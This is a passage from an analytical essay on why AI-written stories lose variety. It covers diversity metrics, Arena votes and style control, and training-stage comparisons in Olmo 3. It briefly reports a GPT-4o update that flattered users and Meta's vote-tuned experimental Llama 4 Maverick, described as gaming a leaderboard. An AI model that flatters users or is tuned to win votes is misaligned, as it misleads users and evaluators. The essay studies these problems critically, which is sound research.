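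The effective number of metaphors depends on how menus, the answers that offer several metaphors, are counted. It is 6.2 if every metaphor on a menu counts, but only 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% of which used the river. A developer who saw only the 6.2 would get the wrong impression of what a typical user receives.

People might choose the river nearly as often, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Neither team had a usable set of human answers to test this. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small pilot set for three prompts but left it out of their results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

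The October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* refers to "two primary visual clusters" and says that the random pairs are only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline. The first version said that solutions were needed at the level of model training, but the revision calls training one part of a broader approach that also includes sampling methods. The revision keeps the 79% figure and the 0.71–0.82 range, which are accurate as measurements of embeddings.

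### When embeddings and labels disagree

The first version's conclusion about training rested partly on min-p's failure to restore variety. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that one sampler's failure is weak evidence about other methods, and tested five rewordings of the prompt across their 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else.

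All five rewordings made the embeddings more varied. One measure was effective rank, which applies the exponential-entropy formula to the directions in which embeddings spread around their average. With the poet prompt, the average effective rank within a model rose from 17.4 to 28.9, and the effective rank of all the models' answers pooled together rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

The result was much weaker when measured with the labels. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. One explanation is that the poet prompt produced fresher wording for the same few ideas.

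Another is that the rewording did produce more ideas but the labelling method missed them. The method kept only ideas that appeared in at least 10 of the 100 labelled answers for a topic. The share of answers that fitted none of the kept ideas rose from 20% to around 40%. If those answers all expressed the same additional idea, the effective number of ideas would stay at about 4.4. If each expressed a different idea, it would rise from about 8 to about 20. (Both are rough calculations from averages across the topics.) The rewording might therefore have more than doubled the number of ideas or hardly changed it, and someone would have to read those answers to find out.

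The evidence is firmer that the most common idea became less dominant. Its share of the answers that fitted a kept idea fell from 48% to about 34%. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

### Counting only good stories

A model can make its outputs more varied by writing nonsense. Shypula and colleagues therefore measured "effective semantic diversity", which counts only differences between outputs of acceptable quality. They compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, using 108 programming tasks and 100 story prompts.

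For stories, an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each one's quality and each pair's similarity from 0 to 1. The distance between two stories was

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

The table shows how the stories changed when preference training followed SFT. Each number is an effect size called Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A large number means the change was large compared with the spread of scores across models and prompt formats, so even a small change can produce a large number if the scores hardly varied.

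| Measure | SFT to DPO | SFT to reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +1.5 | +5.8 |
| Difference between stories, ignoring quality | −1.6 | −4.7 |
| Word-level diversity | +1.1 | +3.6 |
| Difference weighted by quality | +1.0 | +2.8 |

After preference training, the stories used a wider range of phrases but had more similar themes and concepts, so one could use this table to argue that the training makes stories either more or less varied. The stories were also better written. An abstract for the workshop version of the paper says that preference training reduces word-level diversity, but the full paper reports a reduction for programs and an increase for stories.

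The measure in the last row can rise even when good stories are becoming more alike. Suppose SFT stories each have a quality of 0.5, and any two have a similarity of 0.2. The weighted distance between two of them is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.20. If training raises quality to 0.8 and similarity to 0.5, the weighted distance becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.32, an increase of 60%.

Shypula and colleagues separated the two effects only for programs, counting a program as valid if it ran without errors. Among valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. They still produced a larger number of distinct valid programs, because many more of their attempts were valid.

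Whether that is a gain depends on how people use the model. Someone who generates 32 stories and throws away the bad ones benefits from getting more acceptable stories, but someone who asks for one story a day, and usually got a decent one before, mostly notices the repetition. For creative work, developers should report the share of acceptable stories separately from the number of different plots in equal-sized samples of those stories. Human readers should check some of the quality scores, because a judge biased toward the style of preference-trained models would inflate both the quality scores and the weighted measure.

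### Variety in meaning, form and plot

Qiu and colleagues tested how well automatic measures match people's sense of similarity. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, some of which the researchers had edited to vary the form while keeping the content. Each pair got three ratings for similarity of meaning and three for similarity of form. The similarity between whole-answer embeddings correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Using the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.61. Whole-answer similarity correlated at only 0.14 with the ratings of form, which could be chance.

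The researchers then compared 18 models using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They concluded that models say similar things in different words. They based this on a score that is 1 when different models' answers are as similar to each other as one model's own answers are, and 0 when they are only as similar as random pairs. The score was 0.91 using embeddings, which compare meaning, and 0.34 using BLEU, which compares wording.

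But random pairs mostly answer different prompts, so this scale has a weakness similar to the original Hivemind baseline. The results differ without scaling. Embedding distance was 74% larger between models than within them (0.176 against 0.101), while BLEU distance was only 12% larger (0.939 against 0.837). BLEU distance can't exceed 1, so it had little room to increase, and neither comparison is entirely fair.

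The changes over time don't depend on that scale. Qiu and colleagues studied one model a year from each of five open-weight families, from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Embedding distance between different models' answers fell by 10%, but sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%, and differences in how the answers ended more than doubled.

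If this holds more widely, repetition within a model is getting worse, and switching models adds more variety than embedding measures indicate. Some of that variety is superficial, since a different sign-off doesn't make a story more original. The sample was also small. Model sizes and designs changed from year to year, and the significance tests accounted for the choice of prompts but not for the choice of the five model families.

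None of the 25 measures tracks plot, though readers who complain that stories are too similar often mean their plots. *Narrative Flattening* argues that studies based on words and embeddings don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving, and proposes measuring theme, emotion and style instead. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that emotional arcs and types of opening both became less varied even when the training method was designed to preserve variety. Researchers usually test such methods with word-level or embedding measures, so a method could pass those tests and still produce stories that all move from loneliness to comfort.

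*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes one way to measure the shape of a plot. The model receives the beginning of a story, up to the first turning point, and writes the rest. One score compares where the later turning points fall in different versions. The other compares how emotional intensity changes over each story, using smooth curves fitted to estimates for each sentence. Two stories can have different characters and settings and still match on both scores.

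A developer with less time can label each story's opening (as dialogue, description or action, for example), main event and final mood, then calculate the effective number of labels for each. If the number for openings falls from 5 to 2, the openings have become less varied, even if the embedding distance stays the same.

### The right baseline for the question

To test whether training reduced variety, the developer should compare the trained model with the checkpoint from before training. Both models answer the same prompts, so any similarity caused by sharing a prompt affects both results, which removes most of the problem with the Hivemind baseline. Repeating the comparison after every training stage also helps to identify which stage reduced variety.

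Evaluators should make the comparison prompt by prompt. Suppose the effective number of plots falls by an average of 0.5 across 40 prompts, and the standard deviation of the change across prompts is 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√40, or 0.19, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten prompts, the standard error would be 0.38 and the result would be unclear.

Judging whether a model's outputs are varied enough requires human answers to the same prompts, because a comparison with an earlier checkpoint shows only which model is more varied. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared pools of ideas from people with pools from models that imitated a range of people. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including one from people who had used AI to help them think of ideas. Raising the temperature narrowed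 the gap but didn't close it. The study tested short ideas rather than stories, but the results suggest that shared prompts don't fully explain the lack of variety.

Comparisons with humans usually use fifty answers from one model and one answer from each of fifty people. This is reasonable if fifty users will each ask the model once, but harsh if the tool is for one novelist, who would also repeat favourite ideas if asked fifty times.

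Using stories posted online before chatbots became common avoids the risk that a model wrote them. Shypula and colleagues took their prompts from WritingPrompts, a 2018 collection that also contains people's stories. But those writers could often see earlier replies and avoid repeating them, so their stories may be more varied than if the same people had written separately.

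## Testing whether votes reward eye-catching style

Even a model that writes varied stories may write them all in a style that wins votes but soon tires readers. Arena, the public voting site, is a good place to test this because it has collected a very large number of votes and its operators have tried to measure how much style affects them.

### From votes to a creative-writing ranking

An Arena user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before that moment count towards the ranking. Arena puts its Bradley–Terry scores on the scale used for chess ratings. If one model leads another by d points, its chance of winning, ignoring ties, is

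1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the method in *Chatbot Arena* when the site had about 240,000 votes. By 2026, Arena had counted more than 82 million.

Arena discards some votes before it calculates the scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters for heavily repeated prompts, prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, and users whose votes look arbitrary. In 2026, Arena also began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula, as it does for style.

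Arena ranks models for creative writing using only the votes on creative prompts. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* includes stories, poems, lyrics, jokes, explanations of memes and some philosophical questions in this category. The category also covers a request for a humorously sarcastic thank-you email, but not for an ordinary one.

Arena uses a language model to identify creative writing prompts. When it launched the category, it checked this classifier against another model's labels. The classifier found 96.6% of the prompts labeled creative, but only 66.7% of the prompts it selected had that label. Its overall accuracy was 96.1%. These figures imply that about 7.5% of all prompts were labeled creative and that the classifier selected about 11%. A third of the prompts behind the ranking may therefore have little to do with creative writing.

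On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 425 models in this category and about 1.5 million votes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 1,521. A 4-point lead corresponds to winning 50.6% of votes. The model in 15th place had 1,482 points, so it would win about 44% of its comparisons with the leader. With scores this close, voters' mild preference for a stylistic habit could reorder the top of the list. Random variation could too, so Arena publishes a rank spread, the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have.

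The creative ranking doesn't simply follow general ability. A version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 ranks 92nd, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting ranks 163rd. The ranks alone don't show whether the older model writes fiction that people like better or its manner suits voters.

### Adding style to the formula

In August 2024, the research group that then ran the site tried to separate the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) calls the method style control. It adds four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

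log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here s is a model's score. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, or the number of lists, headers or bold phrases), and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The regression estimates the weights and the scores together. A model that wins mainly when its answers are longer gets a lower score than it would without the length term, because that term accounts for some of its wins.

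LMSYS measured each difference relative to the total, as (A − B)/(A + B). A 20-token gap therefore gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then normalised the differences so that the weights would be comparable.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
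| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has its odds multiplied by exp(0.249), or 1.28. Against an equally strong model, it would win 56% of votes. That is worth about 43 points on Arena's scale, the same as the gap between first and 15th place in the 2026 creative-writing ranking. (The weight comes from older votes on all kinds of prompt, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.)

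Formatting matters much less. Bold text multiplies the odds by only 1.02 per standard deviation once the formula includes length. Adding length also lowers the weight for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. Much of the apparent preference for lists is therefore a preference for longer answers, or for something that comes with them.

Style control moved some models a long way in the overall ranking.

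| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The changes were similar on difficult prompts, where GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. LMSYS also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the model stayed 6th overall and gained only one place on difficult prompts.

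Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further in the ranking than controlling for length alone, even though the formatting weights are small. Where scores are close together, a change of a few points can move a model several places, so ranks exaggerate the effect of style. Developers should also look at the change in score.

Style control has since become routine. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary formula the default for its search ranking, saying that style had different effects there than in chat. This implies that style control was already the default for chat. When comparing scores from different dates, it helps to check whether both include style control.

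### What the correction can't separate

The weight on length is a correlation, and a longer answer may be better. Because every model has its own score, the regression learns the weight largely from battles in which a model's answer was unusually long or short for that pairing. If a model's longer stories also tend to have better ideas, the regression attributes the effect of those ideas to length, and the correction then penalises the model for good work. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

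The correction can also be too small, because the effect of any feature it doesn't measure remains in the model's score. Suppose a model opens every bear story with mist rolling in from the sea, and voters like mist. Unless the correction accounts for misty openings, the votes they attract count as evidence of skill. The same applies to flattery, stock characters and tidy endings. Voters also can't detect the repetition, because none of them sees the thousands of other stories with the same opening.

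Headers and lists are also the wrong features to measure in most fiction. A developer with enough creative votes could fit the weights on those votes alone and add features that vary between stories, such as the share of dialogue, the number of similes or whether the ending states a moral. The weights would still show only correlations.

Researchers can test the effect of style better by deliberately changing the answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge machine-written answers with planted flaws, and found that the judges were too lenient towards factual errors. For fiction, an editor could shorten a story without removing any events, and researchers could check whether voters still prefer the longer version. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

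### Enthusiasm and emojis

Tone was the most obvious omission from the first version of style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) added tone and the number of emojis to the controls. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

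These win rates reflect more than tone. According to the post, recent models are more expressive than older ones, so the cheerful answer in a pair often came from the newer and stronger model. It may also have been longer. When the formula included all the features and the models' own scores, the weight was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one, and 0.238 for length. Tone still matters after this adjustment, but far less than a 64% win rate suggests.

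The weight for emojis was −0.004, which is practically zero. If answers with emojis also tend to be more cheerful and longer, tone and length may explain any apparent effect of emojis on votes. Removing only the emojis from a model's answers should leave its win rate about the same.

The adjusted ranking lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7, whose style is plainer. The Maverick result attracted attention because Meta had used the experimental version's unadjusted score to advertise a different model.

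### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, listed an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena called the model "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

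Meta did not deny the tuning. AINews reports that a spokesperson told TechCrunch the experimental model was a "chat optimized version" that also performed well on LMArena. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying in a podcast interview that the released version "actually has no tuning for that at all" and therefore ranked lower.

LMArena then tested the released version, which placed 32nd, below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the creative-writing ranking of November 2026, it was 237th of 425, between GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

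The case is good evidence that a company can tune a model to win votes, but weaker evidence about which habits won them. The two versions differed in length, formatting and tone, and possibly in the quality of their answers. The experimental version fell when style control accounted for length, formatting and tone, which is some evidence that style helped it win votes. The emojis that many people remember from its answers probably didn't win the votes, since their weight was nearly zero.

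Surge AI has criticized Arena much more strongly. The company sells human feedback to AI developers, so it competes with Arena for their attention. In an example Surge gives, the experimental Maverick is asked for the time and responds with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of a simple reply. Surge also examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

The 52% disagreement rate is suspiciously high. If every vote were a choice between two answers, a coin toss would disagree with about half of them, so a true rate of 52% would mean that Arena's votes contained no information about quality. That is hard to believe, because Arena ranks the newest models far above those from 2023. Ties, or the way Surge AI chose its 500 votes, may have raised the figure.

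### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Meta had also tested many versions of its models privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 anonymous Meta models on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The companies could see each version's score and publish only the one they chose. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to AI companies.

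The highest of several scores overstates the winning version's quality on average, even if all the versions are equally good, because the top score is usually partly luck. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 is expected to beat the average by 1.54σ, the best of 27 by about 2σ and the best of 50 by 2.25σ.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions, which requires a σ of about 65, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20, which requires a σ of about 27. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5, close to the random error expected from 3,000 votes.

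The two sides disagree mainly about σ, and each has a different source of variation in mind. LMArena's figure covers only luck, which averages out as new votes arrive, so a score based on enough votes from after the release should be accurate. But if real differences in quality or style between the 27 versions had a σ of 20 points, choosing the best version would gain about 40 points, and that gain would remain as new votes arrived.

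Singh and colleagues tried to measure both on the live site. They entered the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margin of error on each score was about 21 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point gap has a standard error of roughly 17 points, so it is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

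LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is fair if the votes measure what users want. But if voters are biased towards long, cheerful answers, testing 27 versions is an efficient way to find the one that benefits most from that bias, even without training on the votes. This resembles training against a reward model, except that the company selects by hand. Willison makes a related complaint about the site's first reply, which emphasised that it published only the released model's score. Because the other scores are hidden, nobody else can see the selection.

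Companies can also train on the conversations they receive from the site. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't establish a gain on the real ranking. Another reason for caution is that *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures of how well models behave.

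Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test several private versions, but if a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. These rules address lucky scores and substitution, which was the problem in the Maverick case, but they don't stop a company from choosing the version whose style voters like best.

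In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models built from millions of Arena votes. Unless those reward models correct for style, they will carry the voters' preference for longer responses into evaluations without voters.

### Flattery without pairwise votes

In the same month as the Maverick dispute, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them. This episode helps in judging the pairwise format because the feedback OpenAI had just added to the training was not pairwise.

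OpenAI says the GPT-4o update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so a flattering answer can earn one without being preferred to a plain one. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

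Crowd-pleasing behaviour can therefore grow without training on pairwise votes. This fits the earlier evidence that typicality bias also appeared in separate ratings. If the primary reward came from a model fitted to comparisons, as in standard RLHF, pairwise votes may even have limited the flattery.

But the episode doesn't show that the pairwise format is reliable either, since side-by-side votes didn't prevent the mistake. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their clicks, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI also suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, including changes to memory and data freshness, so the thumbs ratings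 may not be the only cause.

Thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings and quick pairwise votes both record a user's first reaction. Praise for a user's story is pleasant at first but tiresome by the tenth draft. Replacing pairwise votes with thumbs ratings would keep this weakness. Asking the same users again after a week of use would address it with either format.

### Brighter pictures

Image generators are the usual example of a drift towards glossy images, since people often complain that their pictures are too smooth and saturated. The overexposed pictures mentioned earlier, from models trained on preference rewards, fit this complaint, but the reward model's own biases may have caused them, and voters might never have chosen them.

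Suppose people compare pictures whose colour saturation ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they usually have a mild preference for the more saturated one. A reward model may learn that more saturation is always better. Training then pushes the generator to 0.8, a level that no voter saw, so the votes are no evidence that people would like it.

The developer can tell the two causes apart by showing people pictures from before and after tuning. If people prefer the oversaturated pictures, the judges' taste is the problem. If people dislike those pictures but the reward model scores them highly, the reward model is inaccurate, and collecting new votes on those pictures should help correct it.

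Both sets of pictures should come from the same prompts and the same random starting noise, so that any difference comes from the tuning. Average brightness, average saturation and the share of pure white pixels are easy to calculate for each set. Uniformity needs a separate check, because a generator can make every picture brighter while keeping their styles distinct, or give every portrait the same soft background without changing the brightness. The spread of each measure across pictures partly shows how uniform they are, but somebody also has to compare the pictures side by side.

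### Is inattention to blame?

A popular explanation for this is that voters don't pay much attention. The technology blog Birchtree compares Arena to taste tests in which people take one sip and prefer the sweeter drink, and to blind phone-camera contests in which the brighter photo nearly always wins. If so, side-by-side votes reward whatever stands out in the first few seconds.

The analogy is plausible, but it isn't evidence about stories, and the Arena data fit it less well than one might expect. Bold text, headers and emojis are the most literally eye-catching features, but their weights are close to zero once the formula includes length. Length has the largest weight, and a hurried reader might just as easily resent a long answer as be impressed by it.

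Readers can prefer easy prose even when they aren't rushing. The general readers in the MFA experiment had to explain their choices in writing, which gave them a reason to pay attention, and they still preferred the prompted models' smoother text.

The votes show that longer answers win more often, that cheerful ones do slightly better than neutral ones, and that a model tuned for voters can rank far above the version its maker releases. To test whether inattention contributes to these results, a developer could randomly divide voters into two groups and show both the same pairs of stories, each pair made up of a full version and a shorter edit. One group would have twenty seconds to choose, while the other could vote only after enough time to read both stories.

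With 2,500 votes in each group, a difference of four percentage points would be nearly three times its standard error. If the long version wins 56% of the quick votes and 50% of the slow ones, haste is a large part of the problem, and a minimum reading time would be an easy remedy. If it wins 56% in both groups, slower voting won't help. The developer would then have to consider whether readers simply like longer stories, and whether that preference is a bias.

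## Finding which training stage causes the loss of variety

A developer whose model keeps writing the same bear story needs to know which training stage the repetition began in. If it began during supervised fine-tuning, collecting better votes won't remove it. The developer can test this by saving the model after each stage, having each saved version write stories, and checking after which stage the variety falls.

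Researchers have attributed the loss of variety to different training stages. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF made a model's answers less varied than SFT did, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Karouzos and colleagues recount that later researchers attributed the narrowing to DPO in stories, reward training in other creative tasks, and SFT in reasoning. The forum argument over text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could not be settled because outsiders had neither the training data nor the intermediate versions of the models. The Allen Institute for AI has released both for Olmo 3.

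### Two routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt with the same sampling settings. One version is the base model. Three belong to the Think line, which reasons in writing before it answers, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with automatically checked answers. The other six go straight from the base model to RL.

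Variety here is the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. Averaged over all the tasks, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RL. The Instruct line lost 38% at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% at RL. The two lines kept similar shares of the original variety, 38% and 34%, but DPO seems to have done little harm in the Think line and much more in the Instruct line.

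On story prompts the two lines look more alike. The win rates are against the base model, with GPT-4.1 mini as judge.

| Stage | Think: distance | Think: effective number | Think: win rate | Instruct: distance | Instruct: effective number | Instruct: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | – | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
| SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98.0% | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
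| RL | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |

SFT removed about half of the base model's variety in both lines (56% in Think and 49% in Instruct). DPO removed another 6% in Think and 9% in Instruct. On these figures, most of the loss of variety in fiction happened before any preference training.

Measuring each stage's loss as a percentage of the base model's variety understates the effect of later stages, because DPO can only remove variety that is left after SFT. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 18% of the remaining variety in the stories and 37% across all 15 tasks, compared with about 11% across those tasks in the Think line.

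The win rates also understate gains near their ceiling. The later Instruct stages raised the win rate from 93.1% to 97.3%, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies that the finished model would beat its own SFT version about 73% of the time. The same calculation for the Think line gives 54%. So the later loss of variety seems to have come with better stories in the Instruct line, at least by the AI judge's ratings, but with very little improvement in the Think line.

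### Why the two lines differ

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. Two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the Think line's roughly 2.3 million examples. The Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. On this account, imitating two similar teachers had already made the Think model's outputs so uniform that DPO could narrow them little further.

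The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the number of teachers. The Instruct data also left out the written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. In addition, the Instruct line started its SFT from the Think line's SFT version rather than the base model. For stories, the score therefore fell from 0.540 in the base model to 0.240 after Think SFT, then rose to 0.276 after Instruct SFT. The 38% average loss "at SFT" combines a large fall with a partial recovery.

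That recovery shows that a second round of SFT can make a narrow model more varied, and that a stage's effect depends on the model it starts from. The same DPO pairs might change a varied model a lot and a uniform one hardly at all, so the Think line's 4% doesn't prove that its preference data were harmless.

Suppressing the written reasoning left the Think models' answers about as uniform on most tasks. Stories became slightly more varied, with the distance rising from 0.199 to 0.245, but that recovers only about 13% of the gap to the base model.

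The six RL-only versions kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories. They won only 49–55% of comparisons with the base model, so their stories had hardly improved. Their training included no reward for creative writing. RL can evidently leave a model's fiction largely unchanged when the reward is unrelated to fiction, but we can infer little from this about the effect of rewarding good stories.

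A more serious limit is that Olmo 3's DPO pairs contained no human votes on stories. The losses of variety at the DPO stage therefore show the effect of training on model-built pairs, and training on human votes could reduce variety in fiction more or less than that.

### Preferences inherited through imitation

Preference training may still be responsible for a large loss of variety that appears during SFT, because a model that has already had preference training may have written the SFT examples. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, for example. If that training made GPT-4's stories alike, a new model that imitates them will pick up the sameness during its own SFT, before it sees any preference pairs. Someone comparing the new model's checkpoints would then attribute the whole loss to SFT.

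The Olmo 3 comparison doesn't show whether the loss of variety comes from imitation itself or from the text being imitated. A developer could test this by running SFT twice from the same base model, once on stories that people wrote and once on a chat model's answers to the same prompts. If only the second version becomes repetitive, the problem lies in the chat model's answers.

### When the prompt does the narrowing

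Differences in prompting also weaken the comparison between the base model and the SFT model. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers often have to prompt them differently from the fine-tuned versions. Some of the apparent effect of fine-tuning may therefore come from the prompt.

*Narrative Flattening* tested this with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. The researchers took human stories from *The New Yorker*, from a guided writing workshop (the Tell Me a Story collection) and from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points and had four versions of the model write the rest from each point. The base model normally received only the opening, while the other three also received an instruction to continue it in the same style and voice. As a control, the researchers also gave the base model that instruction as plain text.

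The table shows how much the style of the continuations varied from story to story, as a multiple of the variation in the human endings.

| Version | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, opening only | 3.02 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Base, with instruction | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| SFT | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| DPO | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| RL | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

For *The New Yorker*, adding a few sentences of instruction reduced the base model's variation from 3.02 to 0.70 without any training. That drop is 93% of the apparent fall between the base model and SFT. For the other two collections, the instruction made almost no difference. I therefore distrust any base-to-SFT comparison that lacks this control, and Karouzos and colleagues don't report one.

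Some of the base model's variety presumably also came from failed stories, since its stories lost to the SFT version's at least 93% of the time.

Comparisons between SFT, DPO and RL avoid most of this trouble, since all three versions follow the same instruction and write usable stories. On StoryStar, SFT increased the variation in style and DPO then cut it by nearly 80%. (StoryStar supplied only 100 stories, but the uncertainty ranges for the two stages are far apart.)

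### How much DPO removes

The table above compares continuations of different stories. *Narrative Flattening* also compared five continuations of the same opening, which is closer to asking one model for the bear story repeatedly. The average distance in style rose by 14% from the base model to SFT. After DPO it was 27% below the base model's, and after RL it was 24% below. Here the loss of variety clearly came from DPO, whereas in the 7-billion-parameter models it came from SFT.

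The two results are compatible because one compares what the stories are about and the other compares how they are written. A continuation also inherits its characters and setting from the opening, which leaves less room for plots to differ. The model sizes and sampling temperatures were different too. Running both measures on one set of stories would show which of these differences matters.

Different qualities can also decline most at different stages of one training run. In the *New Yorker* continuations, sentences expressing conflict fell from 47% of the base model's text to 11% after SFT and 8% after DPO, compared with 20% in the human endings. Surprise and curiosity fell from 33% to 26% and then to 14%, compared with 21% in the human endings. Conflict was therefore below the human level after SFT, while surprise and curiosity fell below it only after DPO. A moderately accurate automatic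 classifier labeled these emotions, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) made a third set of measurements in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, using two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, another open model family from the same institute. To make the three studies comparable, the next table divides the variety lost at DPO by the variety left after SFT.

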